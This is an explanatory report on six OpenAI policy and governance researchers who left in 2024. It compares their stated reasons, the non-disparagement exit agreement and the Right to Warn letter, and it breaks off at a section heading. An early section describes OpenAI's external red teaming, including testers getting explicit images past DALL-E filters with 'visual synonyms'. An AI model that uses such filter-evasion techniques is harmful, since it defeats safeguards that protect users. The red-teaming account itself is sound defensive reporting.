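# Why OpenAI's governance researchers said they left in 2024: their stated reasons compared

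## OpenAI's policy researchers and the events before they left

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, started in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. Its declared mission is to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of the work that humans can do, benefits everyone. OpenAI has employed governance researchers to study how companies should develop and deploy such AI and how governments should regulate it. Six of them left between April and November 2024 and made public statements about leaving. The last of these statements came in January 2025.

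The press mostly reported these exits as part of a long series of departures by "safety researchers", a label that covers people with quite different jobs. This section therefore describes what these six worked on and what happened at the company before they left.

### What the governance staff did

Miles Brundage, who ran much of OpenAI's policy work, gave the fullest description of it in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (October 2024). He credited his teams with starting the company's external red teaming programme, driving its first several system cards and publishing research on regulation, AI agents and computing power. He was describing teams he had managed, but other documents support much of his account.

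External red teaming means asking people outside the company to attack a model and report what goes wrong. OpenAI has done this for its major releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. OpenAI first guesses who might be harmed, by whom and how, and picks testers accordingly. It prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour for the language model GPT-4, and gave more weight to disinformation and bias for DALL-E 3. Staff then decide which version to test. An early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, while a finished one is closer to what users will get. Testers record their prompts to the model and its responses, usually with a risk rating, and staff can turn the findings into automated tests for later models.

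Testing sometimes led OpenAI to change a product. Testers of DALL-E found that they could get sexually explicit pictures past the filters with "visual synonyms", harmless words for things that look like the forbidden ones, and OpenAI strengthened the filters before release. For GPT-4, more than 50 outside experts supplied evidence, but OpenAI decided whether to release the model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which records their involvement, states in its acknowledgements that taking part did not amount to endorsing the company's deployment plans.

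A system card describes the risks OpenAI's staff and testers found in a model and what the company did about them. Work on the GPT-4 card involved much more than looking for bad outputs. One small group did "acceleration forecasting", predicting how much the release would speed up AI development elsewhere. Another studied overreliance, the tendency of users to trust a model more than its accuracy warrants. Others estimated economic effects, work that later had its own sub-team under Brundage.

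The research papers dealt with longer-term questions. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which lists OpenAI among its authors' affiliations, proposed safety standards for the most capable models, a duty on developers to register and report, and a way to enforce compliance. In December 2023 OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, on AI that carries out long tasks with little supervision. Brundage, Steven Adler and Rosie Campbell were among its authors, according to the reference list of *The AI Agent Index* (2025). Brundage also worked on compute governance, the idea that governments can steer AI through the chips it runs on, because chips are physical, countable and made by very few firms.

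Brundage joined OpenAI as a research scientist on the Policy team, became Head of Policy Research, and ended as Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, advising the company's executives and board. His team's name also changed from Policy Research to AGI Readiness, and OpenAI broke up the team when he left in October 2024. The new name covered both OpenAI's readiness to handle increasingly powerful AI and the rest of the world's readiness to manage it, including by regulating OpenAI. Brundage describes giving advice on OpenAI's readiness and mentions no power to stop a release.

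Former employees also speak of "the governance team". That name covered largely the same people as Policy Research, though the exact overlap is unclear. Campbell led a group called Policy Frontiers, which, according to the Roots of Progress Institute's short biography *Rosie Campbell*, studied neglected topics such as the governance of agents and the ethics of digital minds.

### Neither lobbying nor technical safety

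"Policy" at a technology company often means lobbying, which OpenAI also did. The newsletter Obsolete's *End of an Era* (2024) recounts that OpenAI formally opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have put binding safety duties on developers of the largest models. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. Presenting a company's position to legislators is a different job from studying what the rules ought to be, so OpenAI could put its name to a paper on why frontier AI needs regulation and, a year later, oppose a particular bill. OpenAI's lobbying positions should therefore not be read as the researchers' own, though this doesn't show that the researchers disagreed with the company about SB 1047.

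The other closely related group was the Superalignment team, which worked on the technical problem of controlling future AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI gave it four years and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. Its members ran experiments on models, whereas the governance staff mostly dealt with releases, institutions and law. The two groups shared many worries, and journalists often grouped them together, but complaints about computing power for alignment experiments mainly concern the Superalignment team's work.

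### The board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI had already been through one split. Adler joined in December 2020, when it had about 180 people. Within about a week, his manager told him that a group of colleagues was leaving to found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. In *OpenAI's Identity Crisis* (2025), an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that more people left over the next two or three months, and that people at OpenAI kept referring back to that time whenever a new crisis came.

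OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 but left its non-profit board in charge. Brundage wrote at the time that the change had worried him, because the non-profit status was part of what had attracted him to OpenAI, but that the details had reassured him. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid", and removed the president, Greg Brockman, as chairman. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, reported that the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had led the push to remove Altman.

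More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter calling for Altman's return, and hundreds threatened to resign. Investors also pressed for his return, and Sutskever reversed his position. Altman was back five days after his dismissal (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). Brundage was one of the letter's earliest signatories, but a signature from that week is weak evidence of what anyone thought a year later, because Obsolete's writer spoke to at least one signatory who changed their mind as more information came out.

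Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, announced their resignations on 14 May 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI, while Leike wrote a few days later that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By 17 May OpenAI had dissolved their team and folded its work into other research, according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024).

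In September the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and the chief research officer, Bob McGrew, left as well. According to reports that autumn, OpenAI was trying to become a for-profit public benefit corporation, a condition of keeping $6.6 billion it had just raised. By October it had about 1,700 employees, more than twice as many as at the time of the letter. Richard Ngo and Campbell both left that November, and in their farewell messages they each referred to the preceding year, when these events took place.

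### The six people compared

| Person | Role | Years at OpenAI | Left | Public statement | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | 2022–2024 | April 2024, by the 18th | April 2024 | His profile on the forum LessWrong |
| Gretchen Krueger | Policy researcher | 2021 or earlier–2024 | 14 May 2024 | 22 May 2024 | Thread on X |
| Miles Brundage | Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, earlier Head of Policy Research | 2018–2024 | 25 October 2024 | 23 October 2024 | Essay on Substack; message to colleagues, posted on X |
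| Richard Ngo | Governance researcher, reporting to Brundage | 2021–2024 | November 2024 | 13 November 2024 | Message to colleagues, made public the same day |
| Rosie Campbell | Lead of Policy Frontiers | 2021–2024 | Late November 2024 | Late November 2024 | Substack post with her message to colleagues |
| Steven Adler | Researcher on AI agents and AGI readiness, earlier product safety lead | 2020–2024 | Mid-November 2024 | 27 January 2025 | Thread on X |

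Kokotajlo's last day is uncertain; the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024), puts it "on or before April 18". Business Insider reports that Krueger resigned on 14 May, a few hours before she heard the news about Sutskever and Leike, and posted her thread the following week. Her starting date is inferred from her name on a 2021 OpenAI paper. Brundage published his statement two days before he left. Adler made his about ten weeks after leaving; BGR's *ChatGPT Safety Researcher Quits, Says He's 'Pretty Terrified'* (2025) dates his exit to mid-November.

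The job titles also need checking, because some coverage called policy and governance researchers "safety researchers". Fortune (2024) introduced Brundage as an "AI safety researcher" before explaining that he led a team on policy for AGI. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* (2024) is about Ngo, whom the article calls a governance researcher. TIME also describes Kokotajlo as a governance researcher.

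The credits of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* are a better check because OpenAI published them in March 2023, a year before the first of these exits. They list all six people. Krueger co-led the system card, Kokotajlo was one of four people on acceleration forecasting, Brundage was one of three on overreliance, and Ngo contributed to the analysis for the system card. Campbell was working on trust and safety policy, which fits her own account of joining in mid-2021 to build safety rules for OpenAI's developer platform and later moving to Policy Research. The credits show what people worked on and give little evidence of which team employed them, but the work listed for Krueger, Kokotajlo, Brundage and Ngo fits the governance label well.

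Adler is harder to classify as a policy researcher. The GPT-4 credits list him under model safety and early-stage programme management for the launch, and Nolan, citing Adler's LinkedIn profile, calls him a safety researcher. That description fits his first years. He managed product safety, deciding which uses of the models OpenAI would allow and how to detect the rest, and then led the early part of GPT-4's deployment. By his own account, he then moved to the governance team, where he and Campbell led the testing of models for dangerous capabilities, and he finished with research on agents and AGI readiness.

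This report includes him because of that last stretch, and his name on the agents paper supports the choice. A comparison limited to career policy researchers would exclude him and cover five people.

### What counts as a stated reason

People who write about leaving a job tend to mix their reasons with criticism of the employer and good wishes for their colleagues. A stated reason is a cause of leaving that the person gave publicly. A concern voiced on leaving is a worry or criticism that the person wrote about when leaving, without saying it made them leave. An inferred motive is a cause that someone else has suggested.

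In an invented example, a hospital pharmacist writes, "I am leaving because the night shifts are ruining my health. I also think the hospital is too slow to report dosing errors." A local reporter notices that she resigned a week after the hospital cut its pharmacy budget, and writes that the cuts drove her out. The night shifts are her stated reason for leaving. The dosing errors are a concern, although they are more alarming and would make the headline. The budget cuts are the reporter's inference, which may be correct, but the pharmacist has not said so.

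Resignation statements seldom clearly separate reasons for leaving from other concerns. When a writer mentions a criticism alongside a resignation without linking the two, the cautious reading is to count the criticism as a concern, not as a reason for leaving.

A stated reason may also be untrue or incomplete, since it is only what a person was willing to say publicly at the time, under whatever contract then applied. Some people said very little. Cullen O'Keefe left the governance team in the same month as Kokotajlo, after more than four years, and Gizmodo's *Cullen O'Keefe* (2024) quotes him only as continuing to pursue "safe and beneficial AGI" in an independent role. He is not in the table because this doesn't explain why he left.

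## April 2024: Daniel Kokotajlo's loss of confidence and the exit agreement he refused

Daniel Kokotajlo was the first of the six to leave, and between April and June 2024 he explained why in four places. OpenAI had hired him in 2022 to forecast AI progress. Before that, he left a philosophy PhD to work at AI Impacts and then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, two small organisations that study the possible consequences of AI.

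### Four versions of one reason

Kokotajlo first gave his reason publicly in a single line on his profile page at LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. He wrote that he had left the company "due to losing confidence that it would behave responsibly" when AGI was arriving. The words "due to" make this an explicitly stated reason, and it is a fairly modest one. He didn't accuse OpenAI of having already done anything wrong. Nor did he predict that it would behave badly, since a person can lose confidence in a company without being sure that it will act irresponsibly.

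His farewell email to his team was blunter. The New York Times published parts of it in June, in a story that the NZ Herald republished. "The world isn't ready, and we aren't ready," he wrote, adding that he was concerned "we are rushing forward regardless and rationalising our actions". He was complaining about the present as well as the future. He still included himself in that "we" and blamed nobody in particular.

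By 17 May, when he spoke to Vox, he was blaming the leadership. He said he had joined with "substantial hope" that OpenAI would behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI. He said it slowly became clear to him and many others that this would not happen, and that he "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" (quoted in The Decoder).

He gave the fourth version in a thread on X on 4 June, the day he and other current and former AI company staff published the Right to Warn letter, which asked for protection for employees who raise risks. He wrote that he had hoped OpenAI would invest much more in safety research as its systems became more capable, "but OpenAI never made this pivot", and that others had resigned when they realised this. This version is the most useful of the four because outsiders can at least partly check it. He used harsher language with the New York Times, saying that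 OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first.

By June Kokotajlo was helping to run a campaign, and campaigners have a reason to sharpen their stories.

That probably did not happen here, because he had already made the charge of rushing in the April email, and he opened the June thread by repeating the profile line almost word for word. More likely, he added detail as he felt ready to say more. In an early LessWrong exchange under a post by the user simeon_c, he wrote that he was not yet sure what he would want to say and was "a bit scared of media attention".

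### From his forecasts to his resignation

Kokotajlo's reasoning started with when he expected AGI to arrive. In an earlier job he had thought it might come in 2050, but the speed of progress changed his mind, and by June 2024 he gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2027. He also put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. These were roughly his views when he quit, though he has since revised the date more than once. If he was right, OpenAI might have only three years to become a company that could handle the technology, and failure could be catastrophic.

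He did not think its existing safeguards were adequate for that. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. Kokotajlo said such procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down, though Microsoft disputes his main example, a 2022 test of its Bing search engine in India.

In 2023 Kokotajlo told Sam Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety", meaning it should spend more time and resources guarding against AI's risks instead of charging ahead with better models. According to Kokotajlo, Altman claimed to agree, but little changed. Kokotajlo concluded that he could no longer count on the company to act responsibly when it mattered most, and he resigned in April 2024.

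Kokotajlo had hoped OpenAI would behave more responsibly as AGI got closer, so it could have behaved as well in 2024 as in 2022 and still have fallen short of his standard. His complaint was mainly that this improvement never came, whereas Jan Leike described a decline, saying that safety had "taken a backseat" to products.

His loss of confidence also depended heavily on his forecasts. Someone who expected AGI in 2050 and thought disaster unlikely could look at the same safety board and the same answer from Altman and see a company with plenty of time to improve. It may be that no AI company could have satisfied a person who put the chance of catastrophe at 70%, and some of his later remarks suggest this. He told TIME in September 2024 that "a sane civilization" would not be building this technology until it had a better idea of how to keep it safe. He also wanted a democratically accountable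 body in charge, instead of a few private companies racing each other in secret. Still, he had joined OpenAI with substantial hope, so he can't have thought from the start that every AI company was bound to fail. It isn't clear from his public statements how much of the change came from what he saw at OpenAI and how much from his shortening timelines.

The claim that little changed is the step in the argument most open to challenge. The evidence for the conversation with Altman is one participant's account, and OpenAI's promise of computing power to the Superalignment team was, on paper, the kind of shift Kokotajlo wanted.

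Whether that counts against him depends on whether OpenAI kept its promise. Fortune (2024) reported in May, citing half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work, that the company never did and that its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for specialised chips. The team was meant to have four years, but OpenAI dissolved it after less than one, which made it much harder to argue that the chips were still to come. Fortune's report therefore supports Kokotajlo on this point, though it concerns one technical team and not all of the company's safety spending.

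### What could prove him right or wrong

Kokotajlo knew whether he had lost confidence in OpenAI, so his reason is hard to dispute as an account of his own view. But it was also a forecast about OpenAI, and anyone testing that forecast in 2024 had to rely on indirect evidence.

Kokotajlo's loss of confidence would look more justified if OpenAI spent a shrinking share of its resources on safety research while its models improved, released models over its own reviewers' objections, or dropped public commitments once they became expensive. It would look less justified if the company held back a profitable model on safety grounds or accepted outside checks that it could not overrule. A large and lasting shift of computing power into safety research would refute him most directly, since he said this never happened.

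In late May 2024, at about the time it began training its next flagship model, OpenAI announced a new safety and security committee. Creating a committee takes little effort, so it is poor evidence for or against OpenAI's commitment to safety. Such a committee constrains the company only if it sometimes stops something, and Kokotajlo complained that the Deployment Safety Board rarely did.

Kokotajlo also never set out what behaving "responsibly" would require, so he and OpenAI's leaders could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the company was being responsible. How a company behaves well before AGI is only moderate evidence of how it will behave close to it. The company might become more careful as the dangers become obvious, as Kokotajlo had once hoped, or competition might make it less careful.

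In June, OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied in general terms. She said the company was proud of its "track record providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and believed in its scientific approach to risk. She agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and said employees could raise concerns in several ways, including through an anonymous hotline. Held was answering the whole group behind the open letter, so she understandably did not respond to each of Kokotajlo's claims. A good record with existing products is relevant to how a company will behave later, but Kokotajlo was worried about far more powerful systems. Held also did not address how much OpenAI spent on safety research or what Altman had said to Kokotajlo.

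### How the exit agreement worked

Kokotajlo also became known for refusing to sign OpenAI's exit papers. He described OpenAI presenting them to him as he left, and they were not among his stated reasons for leaving. They are relevant to a comparison of resignation statements because they restricted what people could say after leaving.

On 17 May 2024, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper, who had seen the agreement, made its basic terms public in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024). The agreement barred people who signed it from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned.

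OpenAI staff often received most of their expected pay as equity units, and they tended to think of vested units as money already paid. But the units were hard to turn into cash. Because OpenAI was a private company, holders could not sell them on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets current and former staff sell.

Piper's second story for Vox, on 22 May, used hundreds of pages of leaked documents to explain how the threat worked. Under OpenAI's rules, departing employees had 60 days to sign a "general release" or lose their vested units. A general release is ordinarily just a promise not to sue, so an employee who saw the term in the joining papers would have had little reason to expect a lifelong ban on criticism. That ban appeared only in the document OpenAI presented when employees left.

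Companies sometimes pay employees who leave to sign such a ban, usually with extra severance. OpenAI offered departing staff only the equity units they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

Departing employees also had little time to review the exit papers, which expired after seven days in two cases that Piper examined. When one person asked for another week, a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within the seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book".

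Most people gave in, but one former employee declined to sign and sought legal advice. OpenAI then changed its threat, warning him in new documents that he would not be eligible for future tender offers unless he signed. He would still own his units, but he might never be able to sell them. The incorporation documents of the company that handled the equity gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could take part in these sales. They also allowed it to reduce to zero the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed.

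Because of the secrecy clause, a former employee who was happy with OpenAI and one who was afraid to criticise it would both say nothing about the agreement, and might well say nothing about the company either. Silence from people who left under these terms is therefore very weak evidence that they had no complaints.

### What Kokotajlo stood to lose

In his June thread, Kokotajlo wrote that OpenAI had clearly threatened, both in the paperwork and in its communications with him, that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he refused to sign. After he and his wife thought hard about it, he told the company that he could not sign because he did not consider the policy ethical. OpenAI accepted his decision.

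Kokotajlo first estimated the cost in the exchange on LessWrong. He was unsure how to value the equity, but thought it would have been about 85% of his family's net worth "at least". When another user asked what the percentage meant, he confirmed that the family had $15 left for every $85 he was giving up.

Kokotajlo told the New York Times that the equity was worth roughly $1.7 million, while TIME put it at about $2 million three months later. Neither publication explained the difference, which may just be rounding. The price of the units is also uncertain because it depends on occasional sales, such as the one in February 2024 that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Someone may also have confused the equity with the family's total wealth, which would have been $2 million if $1.7 million was 85% of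 it. The lower figure is safer to use because it came from Kokotajlo himself.

Kokotajlo refused the agreement because he wanted to remain free to criticise the company, though he did not yet know what he would say. He told other LessWrong users that he did not know whether the sacrifice was worth it. One commenter then asked whether his speaking freely was worth more than the good he could have done by giving the money away. Someone replied that a non-disparagement agreement with a leading AI company should probably disqualify a person from leadership and policy jobs in AI safety, so the sacrifice was worth it for someone likely to do such work.

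His willingness to lose that much money is strong evidence that he meant what he said about OpenAI, though it doesn't show that he was right.

### Exposure and withdrawal

OpenAI first responded to Piper after her 17 May story appeared. A spokesperson said the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to OpenAI told Piper that, as they understood it, this was a change in policy. Asked whether the policy had changed, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

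Altman apologised on X the next day. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation", but said OpenAI had never used it. He wrote that he had not known about the provision and should have, and that this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running the company. He said a team had already been fixing the paperwork for about a month, and invited former employees who were worried about an old agreement to contact him.

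The LessWrong post *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]* makes a good objection to this apology. Judging OpenAI's honesty requires knowing whether it threatened to take people's equity. The fact that it never took any doesn't settle this, because a threat that works never has to be carried out.

The leaked documents then raised doubts about how much the executives had known. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. But Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day rule. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement, and Altman had signed the incorporation documents in April 2023.

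Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman did know about the clauses. That is plausible, but his signature doesn't prove it, because chief executives sign long documents they haven't read closely. Kwon's signature is harder to explain this way, because the letter was clear and the equity condition was its main point. When Vox asked how the clauses had got into the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

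Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions from staff at a meeting on 22 May. The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from the agreements they had already signed, as described in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It did not release people with "mutual" agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the person leaving.

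Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end, as he confirmed that May, although some early reports said he had surrendered it. Whether he could sell it was less certain. An OpenAI spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work" and that the company did not expect this to change. That statement covers people who join a competitor, but it is less clear that it covers people who criticise the company. Piper noted that OpenAI had not promised to stop excluding critics from sales.

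### What later leavers could and could not say

Miles Brundage, Richard Ngo, Rosie Campbell and Steven Adler all left in October or November 2024, about five months after OpenAI dropped the clause. Under the standard terms, they could criticise the company without risking their vested equity. Their individual exit papers are not public, so this is an inference from the announced policy, but there is no evidence that any of them had special terms.

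It is not known whether Gretchen Krueger signed any exit papers. She resigned on 14 May, three days before Piper's first story, when OpenAI was still using the old ones. She posted her thread on 22 May, after the company had publicly promised not to take anyone's equity but a day before it wrote to its former staff.

All six probably remained bound by confidentiality, and Kokotajlo certainly did. He took on no new obligations when he left, but he had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined, and he told LessWrong users that he was "still not completely free to speak".

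A former employee who writes that OpenAI's leaders neglect safety may break a non-disparagement agreement even if every fact in the post is public, while publishing an unreleased model's test results may break a confidentiality agreement even if the results are flattering. Kokotajlo could therefore say he had lost confidence in OpenAI, but he could not freely publish the internal documents that might have shown why.

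People on LessWrong disagreed about how much confidentiality alone matters. One commenter had signed at least three confidentiality agreements with OpenAI, for a month's work, an event and a talk. He thought them reasonable because he could still discuss anything he had learned elsewhere. Another replied that the agreements for full-time staff seemed much broader. In his experience, people who had signed them didn't want to work out what was legally safe to say, so they shared almost nothing about the organisation. The Right to Warn letter similarly objected that "broad confidentiality agreements" stopped staff from raising concerns with anyone except the companies.

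Kokotajlo's conduct suggests the limits were not absolute. By June he had described a private conversation with the chief executive and an internal dispute about a Microsoft product, and there is no public record of OpenAI taking action against him. He may have thought the agreement permitted these disclosures, or he may have been willing to take the risk. A more cautious person under the same agreement might not have made them.

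This affects how to read the four statements from the autumn and winter. If Brundage or Campbell did not criticise OpenAI on a point, their silence is better evidence of their views than it would have been a year earlier, when criticism could have cost them their equity. Confidentiality still covered much of what they had seen, so if they criticised OpenAI without giving examples, that is weak evidence that they had none.

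## May and June 2024: Gretchen Krueger's concerns and the open letter on retaliation

Gretchen Krueger, who did policy research under Miles Brundage, was the second of the six to leave. She wrote about her decision in a thread on X on 22 May 2024, eight days after giving notice. She listed things she said needed to improve, whereas Kokotajlo had given one reason and added detail to it over two months.

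### The thread of 22 May

Krueger began with thanks. She admired her teammates, felt "the stakes of the work I am stepping away from", and credited Brundage with "mentorship and opportunities of a lifetime", according to CIO News' *Policy researcher Gretchen Kruege exits OpenAI citing concerns overs transparency*. Her concerns were probably not about her own team or her manager.

She then said that she had resigned a few hours before hearing that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike were leaving, and that she had decided "independently", as quoted in Business Insider's *Another OpenAI employee announced she quit over safety concerns* (2024). "I share their concerns," she wrote, adding that she had "additional and overlapping concerns".

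An outsider can only take Krueger's phrase "their concerns" to mean Leike's, because Sutskever's farewell message expressed confidence in OpenAI and mentioned no worries. Leike wrote on 17 May that the company should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]* lists security, monitoring, alignment and "societal impact" among his topics. Krueger had given notice three days earlier, so his posts could not have influenced her decision, though she may have known of the same problems from working there.

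### Seven things to improve

Krueger wrote that "we need to do more" to improve "foundational things", and named seven of them. She gave no example of OpenAI failing at any of the seven, so the illustrations below explain what each could mean at an AI company, not what she reported seeing.

Krueger named decision-making processes first. At an AI company, these determine who decides whether to release a model, what evidence that person must consider, and whether anyone can block the release. Under a poor process, an executive might announce a launch date and leave testers only the time remaining before it.

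Executives are accountable for a decision if someone else can afterwards demand an explanation and impose a consequence. OpenAI's non-profit board had the formal power to do this, but when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, he was back within five days. Krueger didn't mention that episode, though it shows how such a power can fail in practice.

Documentation means the records that staff keep of what they built, tested and decided, and transparency means letting other people see those records. A company can keep excellent records without publishing them, or publish a polished summary of tests that nobody recorded properly. Krueger had co-led the system card for GPT-4, which was supposed to provide both documentation and transparency, so she was well placed to judge how OpenAI handled them.

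"Policy enforcement" could mean enforcing the rules that customers must follow, which do little unless staff look for violations and close accounts. It could also mean enforcing rules the company sets for itself, such as review by the Deployment Safety Board. The Bing test in India, as Kokotajlo describes it, would be an example of a company failing to enforce an internal rule, though Microsoft disputes his account.

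The most unusual of Krueger's concerns was "the care with which we use our own technology". Staff at AI companies use their models at work, often before the public can, to write code, sort user reports or grade other models' answers. If they trust a model too much, its mistakes can end up in the company's products and safety tests. OpenAI had studied this kind of overreliance among its users.

Finally, Krueger wanted better mitigations (measures that reduce harm) for effects on "inequality, rights, and the environment". Inequality could cover who loses work to AI and who can afford to use it. Rights could cover privacy, discrimination and the use of people's writing or pictures to train models. The environmental effects include data centres' use of electricity and water. All of these were already issues with the models of 2024.

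Most of Krueger's list is about how a company runs itself. It doesn't include the word "safety", although Business Insider's headline said she quit over "safety concerns". Her list also depends much less on when AGI will arrive than Kokotajlo's reason does, because a person who expects AGI in 2070, or never, can still want a company to document its decisions and enforce its rules.

Krueger's list is broad, however, and she didn't rank its seven items or describe what would have been good enough. Almost any large company could do more on all seven. OpenAI could have pointed to some improvement on nearly every item without anyone being able to tell whether it had met her concerns.

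### Present harms, future harms and divided critics

Krueger wrote that these concerns mattered to people and communities and could affect how the future is charted, "and by whom". She added that nobody should misread them as "narrow, speculative, or disconnected".

Her choice of adjectives probably reflects a long quarrel among critics of AI. Researchers in AI ethics mostly study harms that already happen, such as biased hiring software, while people in AI safety tend to worry more about catastrophes that future systems could cause. Some in the safety camp have treated the ethics camp's subjects as narrow, and some in the ethics camp have dismissed talk of catastrophe as speculative. Krueger didn't name either camp, so this is an interpretation, but it fits her statement, which endorsed Leike's worries about future models and then raised inequality and the environment.

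She didn't explain why the two kinds of harm belong together. One argument is that they can have the same cause inside a company. If staff release a model before anyone has finished recording its test results, they might miss that it marks down job applicants with foreign names, or that it can help someone make a dangerous virus. Better documentation would expose both problems, and a reviewer with the power to delay the release could act on either.

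This argument is weaker when it comes to resources. A company with limited chips and researchers has to choose between an experiment on controlling future AI and a study of discrimination. Critics can disagree in good faith about that choice even if no one has set them against each other.

Krueger wrote that tech companies "in general" can "sow division" among people who challenge them, which weakens those people's power to hold the companies to account. She cared deeply about preventing this. A company could divide its critics by answering every complaint about present harms with a description of its work on catastrophic risk, or by funding one group of critics and citing that support when another group objects. The critics might then spend their time arguing about who deserves the attention.

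Goldman took the remark to suggest that OpenAI itself was dividing its ethics, safety and governance teams. That reading is understandable, since a remark in a resignation thread probably has something to do with the writer's employer. But Krueger was writing about the industry, and neither accused OpenAI of dividing its teams nor gave an example of it doing so.

Goldman reports that she also pointed to important policy work continuing at OpenAI, including "democratic inputs" (a project on involving the public in setting rules for AI) and the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI's procedure for tracking dangerous capabilities in its models).

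### Reasons for leaving, or proposals?

Krueger announced that she had resigned, said she had concerns, and then listed what "we" needed to improve, including accountability and documentation. She never wrote that she resigned because of anything on the list. Taken alone, the list reads as a set of proposals that an employee who meant to stay could have put in an internal memo.

Krueger's concerns as a whole very probably contributed to her leaving. She wrote "I share their concerns" immediately after saying that she had made her decision independently, and it would be strange to put those sentences side by side if the concerns had played no part in the decision. But there isn't enough evidence to say that any single concern contributed. Saying that she quit over OpenAI's environmental impact, for instance, would go well beyond what she wrote.

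### The Right to Warn letter

Less than two weeks later, on 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven of them were from OpenAI. Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all former employees, signed by name. Two other former employees and all four current ones signed anonymously. The other two signers were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

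Krueger's name is not on the open letter. She could be one of the two former employees who signed anonymously, but she had just criticised OpenAI under her own name, so anonymity would have gained her little. The letter is therefore not good evidence of her views, even though its signers also listed entrenched inequality alongside human extinction among the risks of AI. Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, is the only one of the six who signed by name.

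Nanda signed the letter even though he said he had nothing to warn about at either of the AI companies he had worked for. He signed because he thought any company trying to build AGI had to earn the public's trust, and because he wanted to show that the letter was not only about OpenAI (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, 2024).

The signers argued that AI companies had private information about what their systems could do, how well their safeguards worked and how serious various risks were. In 2024 the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this with governments and none to share it with the public. They also had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and the signers doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could change that. OpenAI, where a non-profit board controlled a business, was the obvious example.

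The signers said that without effective government oversight, employees were "among the few people who can hold" the companies "accountable to the public". But confidentiality agreements prevented employees from raising their concerns with anyone except the companies, and some employees feared retaliation if they tried.

Hilton thought OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was well drafted, but it was voluntary and the company was under great commercial pressure. The team running the tests might not get enough time to do them properly. If that happened, the public would have no good way of finding out, and an employee who noticed could report it only to OpenAI, which had set the deadline.

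The signers asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or similar benefits.
2. To create a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. To support a culture of open criticism, in public as well as in private, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
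4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had already dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers in May, so for OpenAI the letter's new demands were mainly about channels for raising concerns, a culture of open criticism, and the disclosure of confidential information.

### Why whistleblower law did not cover them

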